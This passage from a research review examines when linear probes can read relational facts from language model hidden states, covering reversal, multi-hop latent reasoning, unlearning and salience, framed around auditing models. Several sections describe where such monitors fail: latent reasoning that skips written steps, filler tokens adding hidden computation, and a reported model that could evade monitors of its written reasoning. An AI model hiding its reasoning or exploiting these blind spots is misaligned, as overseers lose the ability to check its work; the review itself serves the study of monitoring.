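When both names were common, the order made no significant difference. OLMo2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern. The comparison covers only true facts, so the model may just be more likely to answer yes when the famous name comes first. Either way, a yes/no probe trained on statements with the famous name first could give different results when the names are swapped.

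Other studies also suggest that models handle symmetry poorly. *Capturing Symmetry and Antisymmetry in Language Models through Symmetry-Aware Training Objectives* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2025) tested whether models could draw the right inferences from symmetric and one-way relations, and found that the models did about as well as chance.

In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify the relation between two words from the words' hidden states. The states reflected the defining properties of one-way relations, such as "is a kind of", moderately well, but they reflected those of symmetric relations (synonyms and antonyms) less well. In the WordNet results from Allen and colleagues, the mostly symmetric relations were the easiest to predict. The two studies measure different things, and neither isolates the effect of symmetry,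 because the symmetric relations also differ from the others in meaning.

Models can mislabel inverse relations even when the prompt contains the relevant sentence. Efeoglu and Paschke (2026), in *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models*, gave five small open models a sentence and asked them to label the relation from one entity to the other, then asked again with the entities swapped. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B had an average F1 score of 25% in one direction and 67% in the other. Some of the errors may come from how the prompts define the relations. In the paper's example, the correct label for the relation from Aage Bohr to his father Niels is "child". But some prompts define "child" to mean that the object is the subject's child, which would make Niels the child of Aage.

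No published study appears to vary symmetry alone and measure how well a linear probe reads the relation in a large pretrained model. Rohweder and colleagues control for cardinality and for how common the answer's tokens are, but not for symmetry. A good test could take a set of wives and ask for each woman's "spouse" and her "husband". The people, the answers and the number of subjects per object would stay the same, and only the relation's symmetry would change.

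### A separate test for each direction

A probe that reads B from the state at A's name doesn't show whether the model can recall A from B. An LRE for "mother" might read "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" from the state at "Tom Cruise", but the reverse question depends on the state at "Mary Lee Pfeiffer", which the LRE doesn't read. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, LREs worked for a few relations in some models, and those models couldn't reverse facts.

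Auditing a model that can answer in both directions may still require a separate probe for each direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal states of models that had learned to reverse facts, and found that the states for a fact and its reverse were far apart. They subtracted the reversed fact's state from the original's and trained a linear probe to distinguish this difference from the difference between the states of two separate facts. For Gemma, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. For BERT, it mostly confused them with pairs of facts about the same subject. This rules out a fixed shift between the states for the two directions, although a matrix might still map one to the other.

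A bilinear probe gives a pair of people one score, and transposing its matrix gives the same score to the reversed pair. It can therefore detect that the model links Tom Cruise with Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not which of them the model could name when given the other. To find that out, an auditor has to question the model in both directions, or build and validate a probe at each name.

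## Facts that follow from combining other facts

A model has to combine two facts to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine": John Lennon performed the song, and he was married to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, because he is the object of one fact and the subject of the other. A model can store both facts without linking the song to Ono. Her name may then be absent from every hidden state until someone asks the question, and perhaps until the model has written that the performer is John Lennon. A linear monitor could therefore fail to detect Ono in the hidden states at the song's title, although the model can work out the answer in a sentence.

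### Chaining two linear maps

An auditor might try to get round this by chaining two LREs, one for "performer of" (W₁ and b₁) and one for "spouse of" (W₂ and b₂). Feeding the output of the performer map into the spouse map gives

W₂(W₁s + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁s + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

which is again a matrix times s plus a constant, so the chain is also an affine map.

Any two maps of matching size can be composed, but the result is meaningful only if the performer map outputs the kind of vector the spouse map takes as input. LREs don't meet this condition because their input comes from a middle layer and their output is a last-layer vector. Suppose the middle layer represents Lennon as (1, 0) and Paul McCartney as (0, 1), while the last layer uses (0, 1) when the model is about to output "Lennon" and (1, 0) when it is about to output "McCartney". The performer map correctly outputs (0, 1) for Lennon. The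 spouse map interprets that vector as McCartney and returns McCartney's wife, and nothing in the output reveals the mistake.

One fix is to fit a third affine map that translates last-layer states into middle-layer states. This keeps the whole chain affine, but one translation may not work for every entity. Kim and colleagues avoided the need for translation in their matrix-product tests by reading the subject and the object at the same layer. Another fix is to decode the performer map's output, put the resulting name into a new prompt and apply the spouse map there. An LRE gives only the first token of the name, such as "John", so the auditor would have to complete it.

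With either repair, the auditor combines the facts. A chain that ends in "Yoko" is evidence that the model holds both facts, but not that it ever combines them.

Chaining maps also compounds errors. If two maps are each right for 80% of subjects and their errors are independent, both are right for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. Adding a third such map lowers this to 51%. If the errors aren't independent, the figure for two maps can be anywhere from 60%, when they never fail on the same subject, to 80%, when they always fail together.

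Most LREs are less accurate than this. Based on the GPT-J scores from Hernandez and colleagues, going from a landmark to its country and then to the capital would work about 32% of the time (0.36 × 0.88), and going from a person to their father and then to the father's mother would work about 1% of the time (0.07 × 0.14). At the 41% average that Christ and colleagues report for Jacobian LREs, two steps would work about 17% of the time.

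These are rough estimates. A map may do worse on another map's approximate output than on the real hidden states used to test it. But a wrong bridge can still lead to the right answer if many subjects share an object. For example, a chain that wrongly places the Eiffel Tower in Spain will still place it in Europe.

### How often models combine facts without writing

Models themselves often fail to combine facts they can recall separately. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of one to two billion parameters on 20 two-step questions. Each model could recall at least 39 of the 40 underlying facts, so if errors on the two steps were independent, it should have answered 19 or 20 questions correctly. The models got only 11 or 12 right on the first phrasing. They typically stopped at the intermediate answer, giving "Denmark" when asked for the capital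 of Hamlet's country.

Much larger models have the same trouble. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, using only chains whose individual facts each model knew. With reasoning switched off, the open models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron correctly answered 37–64% of two-fact questions from memory, and at most 12% of questions that combined four or more facts. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three answered every two-fact question correctly. They can therefore combine two facts without writing out any reasoning, but do so much less reliably when they must also recall the facts.

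A model can answer correctly without combining facts. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "the United States" because her name often appears near the name of that country. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, therefore excludes questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

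Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reduced such shortcuts by linking largely unrelated facts. One question was which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-fact questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and Gemini 3 Pro 60%. On three-fact questions, the scores were 3.9%, 7% and 34%. The Gemini figures are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround.

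The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with meaningless filler, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini's two-fact score was 46%. The extra tokens seem to let the model compute more, so a monitor that reads only the question might miss the step where the answer appears.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, goes further in combining facts. Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, wrote 24 puzzles for the model and checked that it used no reasoning tokens. One puzzle starts from a capital city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in that inventor's surname and then give the chemical element with that atomic number. Subramani made this puzzle harder by describing the capital less and less directly.

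| Starting point of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| The capital itself | 100% | 30% |
| The river it lies on | 70% | 0% |
| Another city on that river | 62% | 4% |
| A person born in that other city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can connect about four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. The puzzles are a small, informal sample, and Astra may have skipped steps in some of them. Still, an auditor can no longer assume that a model must write out its reasoning to connect several facts.

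### Why two known facts may not combine

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe earlier evidence from pretrained models as inconclusive. For example, Yang and others found in 2024 that success varied widely between subject areas. To rule out memorised answers, Balesni and colleagues taught invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o.

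The training data covered 693 such chains, with 30 paraphrases of every question. For 450 of them, it also included the combined question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), so the models could learn to combine facts. On the other 243 chains, the models could recall each fact and usually combine them in writing, but their direct answers to the combined question were no better than chance.

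Direct answers beat chance when the two facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, or when the model had learned one of them in its original training. For example, the researchers taught Llama that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. Llama knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, compared with the 64% or so expected if its errors on the two facts were independent.

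Balesni and colleagues suspect that the model learns to use the bridge in two incompatible ways. Learning who Russ married teaches it to produce "Hay", while learning where Hay was born teaches it to look up a fact when it reads "Hay". If the two representations differ, the model can't use the result of the first lookup to start the second. The same mismatch stops two LREs from chaining.

Later experiments support this explanation. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026), three models learned new facts through ordinary fine-tuning. They answered 76–80% of questions correctly when the new object was the final answer, but only 26–30% when they had to use it to recall something they already knew. The 76–80% range comes from only 25 to 40 questions per model. The paper's own training method raised the 26–30% range to 49–63%.

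In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer model from scratch on random facts and some of the two-step questions that follow from them. The model learned to answer a new two-step question only if other training questions had used the same fact for their second step. If the fact needed for the first step had never appeared in a two-step training question, the model improved later in training and less completely.

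When the top four layers shared their weights with the bottom four, so that the model ran the same layers twice, the model succeeded on every type of two-step question. The second pass can look up a fact about the bridge with the same weights that the first pass uses for names in the text.

Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts. This may be relevant to Astra, because Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that it has a looped design. Without such a design, the ability to combine facts seems to develop slowly. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), only the largest models, which had eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text, did better than guessing on very simple two-step questions about birth years. Their advantage mostly vanished after 500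 tokens of background text.

### Where the bridge and the answer are readable

When a model does combine two facts, a monitor can sometimes read both the bridge and the answer. Zhang and colleagues applied their model's own linear output map to the hidden states at each layer. By layer 5, the bridge had a high probability at the token for the first relation. After that layer, the probability of the answer rose at the token for the second relation. To check that the model used the bridge state, they replaced it with the same entity's state from a different fact. Late in training, the model usually still gave the right answer, but it failed when they replaced the state with noise.

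They also fitted linear maps from each layer to the last one. From layer 5, the fit was nearly perfect for single facts but much worse for two-step questions. This may be because the information needed for a two-step answer isn't there yet, rather than because the model encodes composed facts non-linearly. By layer 5, the state at the relation token already contains the answer for a single fact, but for a two-step question attention still has to bring in the bridge from another token. A monitor for a composed fact therefore has to read the right token as well as the right layer.

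The bridge is also readable in a small model that reasons in hidden states instead of words. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) used an arithmetic task in which each step multiplies the current number by the next input, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 50. With inputs 3, 7 and 2, the bridge is 22 and the answer is 45. The model's output map could decode the bridge before the model gave its answer. Looped models can solve longer chains. In *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), intermediate entities became decodable over successive loops, and one model solved chains of 25 steps by its tenth loop. A monitor that reads only the final loop could miss the intermediate entities.

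In larger pretrained models, the bridge doesn't always become readable before the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B answered correctly, copied hidden states into another prompt, and checked which entities the model then named. In Llama, for two-fact questions, the bridge first became readable at the subject's name around layer 5 on average, and the answer at the end of the question around layer 10. For four-fact questions, the answer became readable around layer 4, before the first bridge at around layer 6.

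Liu and colleagues interpret this early answer as something like an intuition, which later layers can confirm or override. Their readout is noisy in early layers, although the order stayed the same after they filtered out unreliable outputs. It also uses the whole model to interpret a state, so these results don't show that a linear probe could read the same entities. But they suggest that a readable answer doesn't prove that the model has finished, or even started, the intermediate steps.

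Sometimes a monitor can read the bridge but not the answer. In the two-step questions that Zhang and colleagues' model failed, the lower layers still built a correct bridge state, but the upper layers couldn't use it to find the answer. A monitor that detects "John Lennon" but not "Yoko Ono" may therefore be correctly showing that the model completed only the first step. An auditor who wants to know whether the model could complete the second step should test that fact separately, with Lennon's name in the prompt.

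In other cases, neither may be readable until the model reasons in text. Balesni and colleagues trained Llama to make the bridge readable at layer 10, on the last token of its description. This worked almost perfectly on the training questions but hardly at all on new ones, and direct answers did not improve. The final runs tried only one layer and token, and they didn't train a separate probe, so the bridge may have been readable elsewhere. But the result shows that a linear readout of the bridge can work well on familiar questions and still fail on new combinations of facts.

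### What written reasoning adds

Once a model writes out its reasoning, the bridge appears in the text. This also removes the mismatch between LREs, because the hidden state at a written name such as "John Lennon" is an ordinary subject state, which a map for "spouse of" can decode. An auditor can then monitor a long chain one fact at a time, without a single linear map that covers all of it.

This helps only with steps that the model writes down, and newer models can do more steps without writing them down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that, without written reasoning, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes. Subramani puts the figure for earlier models at two to three minutes.

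A model might also write reasoning that hides what it is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* warns that Astra could evade monitors of its written reasoning under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which the model was instructed to do so, and OpenAI had found no sign of messages concealed in ordinary-looking text. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also reported that the model is substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than GPT-5.6. Hidden states may be the only evidence of steps that a model leaves out or disguises.

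### Deducing a deleted fact

A fact is also hard to delete when it follows from other facts. In *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model trained to unlearn that Wyatt Ross is Camila Flores's child. If the model retains the facts that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross and that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross, anyone can deduce the deleted fact. (In real life Wyatt might be Camila's stepchild, but in their invented data a father's wife is always the child's mother.) They call a fact deeply unlearned only if it no longer follows from the remaining facts under a given set of rules.

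Two scores measure this. Recall is the share of a smallest sufficient set of facts that the method has removed. If there are several such sets, recall uses the one with the highest share removed. Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that survive. In the example, removing the child fact and either of the other two would be enough, so a method that removes only the child fact has a recall of one half.

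Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, with 48 rules connecting the relationships. They then tried to remove each of 55 facts separately. They measured recall, the share of the facts needing removal that were removed, and accuracy, the share of other facts the model kept. None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both. The best average accuracy once recall reached 0.8 was 0.77, so the model lost nearly a quarter of the other facts when one was deleted. Removing a fact is difficult partly because the facts that imply it can themselves follow from others, so a single deletion can require removing more than ten facts.

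Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, looked for such supporting facts in two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, using relationships from the Harry Potter books. They asked the model about each character and followed up every name in its answers. They then added names decoded from the model's middle layers that were missing from those answers, and asked the model whether a relation existed for each new name. With the extra names, they found at least one supporting path for 93% of target facts in Gemma, up from 76%, and 96% in Qwen, up from 91%.

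Following up on decoded names is a good use of an imperfect monitor, because a wrong reading leads only to an extra question. However, the search with decoded names also had more candidates to follow up. Asking the model the same questions several times might have uncovered some of the same paths.

Removing every supporting fact can do a lot of damage, so Wang and colleagues looked for the least damaging set of facts to remove that would still block every way of inferring the target fact. Suppose a model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings either because Arthur is the father of both or because Molly is the mother of both. Removing one of the two facts about Arthur and one of the two about Molly is enough, and the method chooses the ones the model is least confident about. The table shows the results for Gemma with one unlearning method, which also trains the model on facts it should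 keep.

| Facts removed | How far supporting paths were weakened (0 to 1) | Answers about nearby facts left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The target only | 0.39 | 93% |
| The target and all supporting facts found | 1.00 | 20% |
| The target and the cheapest set | 0.58 | 84% |

Removing the smallest set of facts did much less damage but left many supporting paths in place. In Qwen, removing only the targets weakened these paths by about 0.8 with most methods, which suggests that unlearning one fact can also damage related ones. When the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, the same approach left the paths largely intact or even strengthened them.

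Both studies check whether the supporting facts remain, not whether the model combines them by itself. Balesni and colleagues' results show that a model might know Wyatt's father and Camila's husband but be unable to say directly who Camila's child is. A probe for the deleted fact could then correctly find nothing. But a person can ask the model for the two remaining facts separately and deduce the deleted one, so an auditor has to check for those two facts too.

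## Other predictors: salience, training frequency and shared properties

Cardinality, symmetry and composition are properties of a relation, so they are the same for every model. Whether a linear map works may depend more on how often a model's training text mentions the subject and object together, and on whether the object is among the first things the model associates with the subject. A map may also succeed by detecting something broader than the relation, such as whether the subject has to do with France.

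### Salience and the entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues propose that an LRE works when the answer is salient, meaning that the model readily retrieves it before anyone asks for it. They measure salience with the entity lens, a tool they adapted from the Jacobian lens.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens to find words that a model is ready to say, whether or not it says them next. For each layer, they compute

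J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

where h is the hidden state at one token and h_final is the last-layer state at that token or a later one. The average covers 1,000 varied prompts, which should cancel out whatever is specific to any one of them. Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the model's output map gives a ranked list of words. An older tool, the logit lens, skips J and applies the output map directly, so it works only if the middle layer and the last layer use the same directions. The Jacobian lens corrects for differences between layers, but its readings are still noisy in roughly the first third of the model, and it can return only single tokens.

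The entity lens replaces the varied prompts with a single neutral one, "{} is known for", where the braces stand for the subject's name. Rohweder and colleagues compute a Jacobian Jᵢ for each of several reference entities of the same type as the subject, such as other countries. In the simpler version of the lens, they multiply the subject's state s by each Jacobian and average the results:

mean of Jᵢs

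The contrastive version subtracts each reference entity's state sᵢ first:

mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The contrastive version should favour "vodka" over "Europe" for Russia, because "Europe" also fits Spain and Italy. But it can cancel the correct answer if the reference entities share it. On a test of people's native languages, the median rank of "French" for 61 French speakers was 47 when the eight reference people were non-French and 665 when they were French. In the simpler version, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82.

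Neither version uses the relation or any of its objects. To score a relation, the researchers ask the model about it for each subject in the usual way, then look up the rank of each answer in the lens's output. In OLMo-3-7B, the median rank was about 7 for capitals, 17 for athletes' sports, 5,000 for fathers and 32,000 for chief executives. Across 28 relations, the contrastive lens score had a rank correlation of 0.7355 with LRE faithfulness.

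Controlling for the number of subjects per object (k) raised the correlation to 0.757. Controlling for how probable the answer token is in general gave 0.755, and controlling for both gave 0.784. The result doesn't depend on any single type of subject, since leaving out each type in turn gave correlations between 0.70 and 0.80.

Results for other models are less consistent:

| Model | Contrastive entity lens | Logit lens |
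|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.47 |

The much simpler logit lens predicts faithfulness better than the entity lens on Qwen3 8B and slightly better on GPT-J. The entity lens is also sensitive to the prompt. On Qwen3 8B, the original prompt gave a correlation of only 0.34, and adding a blank line before it raised the correlation to 0.66. The researchers explain that a subject at the start of a text gets an abnormally large hidden state, which the blank line avoids. But they looked for a better prompt only after seeing the low score, and the eight prompts they tried gave correlations from 0.24 to 0.73.

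The faithfulness scores are also somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues used the same subjects to choose each LRE's layer and scaling factor and to score it. They caution that the result is a correlation and doesn't show that LREs use the information the entity lens reads.

Because the entity lens is a linear map, its success in predicting where LREs work is less surprising. If it ranks "Paris" highly for France, then a linear map can read "Paris" from the state at "France", and we would expect an LRE built for capitals to do the same. The lens can therefore predict where LREs will work without explaining why the answer is linearly readable.

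A second measure of salience avoids this problem because it doesn't involve a linear map. For 14 relations, Rohweder and colleagues had the model write freely about each subject and checked whether the correct object appeared in the text. It appeared for 96% of cities' countries, 29% of countries' capitals, 11% of fathers and 10% of mothers. They compared these figures only with the lens, but comparing them with the faithfulness scores gives a rank correlation of about 0.70. Salience therefore predicts faithfulness on this measure too, although 14 relations is a small sample.

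An effect of salience would also fit the earlier evidence that a model adds facts about a subject as it processes the name. Results from Ravfogel and colleagues support that evidence, since their linear maps read answers much better from middle and late layers than from the initial embedding.

### Swapping parts of the map

An LRE adds a constant b to a term βWs that depends on the subject. If the subject term mostly carries the subject's salient associations, it shouldn't matter much which relation it comes from. Rohweder and colleagues tested this by combining the constant from one relation with the subject term from another. They paired relations that share subjects, matching countries' capitals with their largest cities and athletes' sports with their positions. For the country relations, they chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that a correct answer would show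 which relation the map had computed.

The table shows how many answers were correct.

| Relation | Subjects | Original LRE | Subject term from the paired relation | Entity lens as subject term | Entity lens for a different subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 22 | 12 | 12 | 7 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Position | 24 | 19 | 21 | 18 | 6 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 21 | 3 |

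The constant from the capital map still produced 12 capitals when combined with the subject term for largest cities. To see how this could happen, suppose the subject term for Australia gives Sydney a score of 5, Canberra 4 and Paris 0, while the constant for capitals gives them 0, 3 and 4. The totals are 5, 7 and 4, so Canberra scores highest even though neither part ranks it first. Here the subject term supplies words associated with Australia, and the constant picks out the capital among them.

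The entity lens did almost as well as the original subject term for athletes, but it kept only about half of the correct answers for countries. The subject term for countries therefore seems to contain something that the neutral prompt doesn't bring out. The experiment covers only four relations, and the researchers chose the scaling factor on an earlier version that used many of the same subjects. They couldn't run the most interesting comparison, between mothers and fathers, because the LREs for those relations almost never work.

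### How often the training text mentions a fact

Training frequency is a different possible explanation. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 factual relations in GPT-J and two earlier OLMo models (one and seven billion parameters). They measured causality, the share of edits made with the inverted map that succeed. They prefer it to faithfulness, which default answers can inflate.

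OLMo's training data are public, and its developers released copies of the models from different stages of training. This let Merullo and colleagues count how often each subject and object had appeared in the same training sequence by each of eight stages. Causality correlated at 0.82 with this count, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency and 0.59 for the object's.

Average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose subjects and objects had appeared together, on average, at least a rough threshold of 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Relations above the threshold had good LREs even early in training, so the amount of exposure seems to matter more than how long the model has trained. Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs. The two larger models had lower thresholds, which suggests that larger models need less exposure, but three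 models are too few to establish this.

Frequent facts are easier to learn, but that may not fully explain why frequency matters. Accuracy did correlate with causality, at 0.74, but OLMo-7B could name the right constellation for 84% of stars, while edits with the LRE worked only 44% of the time. Those stars and constellations appear together only about 21 times on average. An auditor who checked this relation with an LRE could easily conclude that the model knows much less about it than it does.

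The link between training frequency and LRE scores is strong enough that the scores can help estimate frequency. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression on OLMo-7B to estimate how often an object's name appears in the training data, using LRE scores along with the model's accuracy and confidence. When applied to GPT-J, its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true frequency 65% of the time, compared with 42% without the LRE scores and 31% for always predicting the average. Some errors were far larger, including a 346-fold overestimate for the constellation Boötes.

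Nobody has retrained these models with the frequencies changed, so these results don't show that frequency causes linear structure. The correlation was weaker, at 0.42, for eight common-sense relations such as the colour of a fruit. Co-occurrence may be a poor measure for those relations, since a text can describe what historians do without using the exact words in the dataset.

Rohweder and colleagues repeated the counts with OLMo-3-7B's training documents and got a different ranking. Faithfulness correlated at 0.57 with the number of documents mentioning the object, 0.46 with the number mentioning both subject and object, and only 0.14 with the number mentioning the subject. The two studies differ in their models, relations, counting methods and outcome measures. The choice of outcome measure alone could matter, because Sakata and colleagues found that a model can score well on linear readout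 and badly on linear edits. Both frequency studies support a link between frequency and linear maps, but they differ on which frequency matters most.

In Rohweder and colleagues' counts, one of the better predictors of faithfulness was the share of documents mentioning a subject that also mention its object. Pooled over each relation's facts, this share correlated with faithfulness at 0.55. It comes close to measuring salience in the training text, so frequency and salience may reflect the same cause. For example, a model may retrieve Paris when it processes "France" because texts about France often mention Paris.

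### Maps that read shared properties

An LRE may also work because it extracts a property that many relations share. Christ and colleagues tested this by applying each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. If the map from cities to their countries also gives the correct countries for landmarks, it can't depend on anything specific to cities.

On the 47 relations from Hernandez and colleagues, most maps worked best on their own relation, though a few scored above 70% on another. Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations with more overlap and found groups of interchangeable maps. The maps for the country where a landmark is located and the country where people speak a language worked on each other's subjects, as did the maps for the opposites of nouns and adjectives. Maps for the gender a model associates with an occupation, a degree subject or a character trait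 scored about 65% on one another. The researchers conclude that the maps mostly extract broad properties instead of specific relations.

The evidence is stronger for countries than for gender, because the gender relations have only two answers and always giving the more common one would score at least 50%. Even when relations share a kind of answer, their maps don't always work on one another. The researchers expected all gender relations to form one group, but the relations split into two, one for roles such as occupations and one for the names of people such as actors and athletes. The maps for relations about age didn't work on one another at all. Some overlap has little to do with meaning. The map for a word's first letter works on superlatives, probably because "fast" and "fastest" begin with the same token.

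Shared structure should make a collection of maps easy to compress. In GPT-J, one matrix has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so 47 of them have about 788 million. Christ and colleagues replaced them with a single small network that reduces the subject's state to a few numbers, combines these with a short description of the relation and expands the result into an output state. With 50 numbers for the subject, 8 for the relation and 50 for the output, the network needs

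4,096 × (50 + 8 + 50) + 50 × 8 × 50 = 462,368

parameters. Networks with fewer than a million parameters matched the correct answers better than the 47 separate LREs. Part of the gain probably comes from training, since the network learned from the correct answers and each LRE used only eight examples. But networks also beat separately trained small matrices of similar total size, so the maps do seem to share structure.

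If the maps share enough structure, it should be possible to predict the map for a new relation. A network trained on arithmetic relations such as "plus 6" and "minus 3" produced maps for held-out arithmetic relations that averaged 96% accuracy. On general knowledge, this approach succeeded only when a held-out relation was so similar to one in training that the two could use the same map. Arithmetic operations differ from one another in a regular way, whereas the maps for reading countries and colours are of little use in predicting the map for chief executives.

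A probe may detect a category associated with the subject instead of the fact an auditor wants to check. Albert Camus was born in Algeria but is known as a French writer. A map that reads how strongly a name is associated with each country might give "France" as his birthplace, even if the model can answer correctly. Rohweder and colleagues saw errors like this in their test of 22 countries, where OLMo itself named every capital correctly. The LRE gave "Paris" for both Ivory Coast and Morocco, and "Geneva" for Switzerland. For most subjects, the strongest association is also the correct answer, so a high average score can hide the problem. A better test would use subjects for which the two differ.

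Models themselves may give answers based on the category alone. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* tested four models on 15 relations with 200 invented subjects each, such as a landmark called Tedoso Hall. The models should have declined to answer, but they often made something up, such as "United States". They did so more often for relations that a linear map fits well, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. In those relations, wrong answers about real subjects were also more likely to be of the right type.

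The paper suggests that a linear relation gives the model an easy way to produce a plausible object for any subject. Some of the effect may instead come from the choice of relations, since guessing a country is easier than guessing the name of a stranger's father. The researchers controlled for several such differences but say they couldn't fully separate them. They also didn't apply the LREs to the invented subjects, so it is unknown whether the LREs would produce the same false answers. If they did, a plausible output from an LRE wouldn't be evidence that the model had learned the fact.

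A probe can identify a relation without identifying its object, so it can be easy to detect that a model is about to name a constellation but much harder to detect which one. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to tell which of 16 relations a sentence expresses, just before the model writes the second entity. For Llama-3.1-8B, the F1 score was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". But an LRE for constellations reproduced OLMo's answer for only 47% of stars.

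Popovič and Färber's probes did worse on relations with many possible objects and on relations whose entity pairs are also linked in other ways. If two people are both colleagues and spouses, for example, the model may represent both links in overlapping directions. The researchers caution that they can't distinguish this explanation from others, such as broad relations being harder for the model to recognise.

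### Faults in the measurements

Some differences between relations come from how researchers score them. First-token scoring reduces many universities to "University". This problem is even bigger for parents' names, because 58% of the fathers' names and 61% of the mothers' share their first token with another name in the same list.

Scoring only the blank space before US presidents' birth and election years gave both relations perfect faithfulness, although their salience was low. Leaving this error in would also have weakened the main result on salience, lowering its correlation with faithfulness from 0.7355 to 0.416.

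Unbalanced answers can inflate scores too. Merullo and colleagues dropped the relation between landmarks and continents because 74% of its answers are Antarctica. Rohweder and colleagues kept it and found 92% faithfulness, which is less impressive because always answering "Antarctica" could also score well.

Models can also confuse a subject with something better known. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the entity lens ranked "whistlebl" first, apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work on whistleblowing. For the actor Barry Sobel, it returned words that fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it returned words related to machining, because CNC also stands for computerised numerical control. In such cases a probe may correctly read what the model associates with the name and still get the fact wrong, because those associations belong to a different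 entity.

These faults may explain why salience predicts individual facts poorly. Within individual relations, the correlation between an answer's rank in the entity lens and its rank in the LRE ranged from −0.40 (for people's universities) to 0.66, with a median of 0.24. Salience can therefore help an auditor choose which relations to monitor, but it is a weak predictor of whether the monitor will catch a particular fact.

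### Comparing the predictors

The table compares the predictors on the same outcome, LRE faithfulness across 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B.

| Predictor | Rank correlation with faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Salience (contrastive entity lens) | 0.74 |
| Number of distinct answers | −0.70 |
| Documents mentioning the object | 0.57 |
| Documents mentioning subject and object | 0.46 |
| Subjects per object (k) | 0.36 |
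| Documents mentioning the subject | 0.14 |
| General probability of the answer token | −0.11 |

Salience is the best predictor, but the number of distinct answers comes close and requires no access to the model. The two overlap, because relations with many answers tend to have less salient ones. Rohweder and colleagues tested salience together with k but not with the number of answers. Their published scores show that each predicts something the other misses. Controlling for the number of answers weakens the correlation for salience from 0.74 to about 0.60, and controlling for salience weakens the correlation for the number of answers from −0.70 to about −0.54.

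Nobody has yet tested frequency jointly with salience or with the number of answers. Controlling for the answer token's general probability doesn't replace such a test. That probability, measured after a generic opening, barely correlates with faithfulness, whereas the number of documents mentioning the object correlates with it at 0.57. Object frequency also varies with the kind of answer, since countries and sports are both few in number and common in text. With only 28 relations, many of which share subjects, statistics alone may not be able to separate these explanations.

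The evidence on shared properties is harder to compare because it concerns what information a map uses, not how well the map works. Shared properties could even explain why maps work well for relations with few answers. A map for countries or languages can rely on a property that the model uses for many kinds of subject, but no such property gives the name of someone's father.

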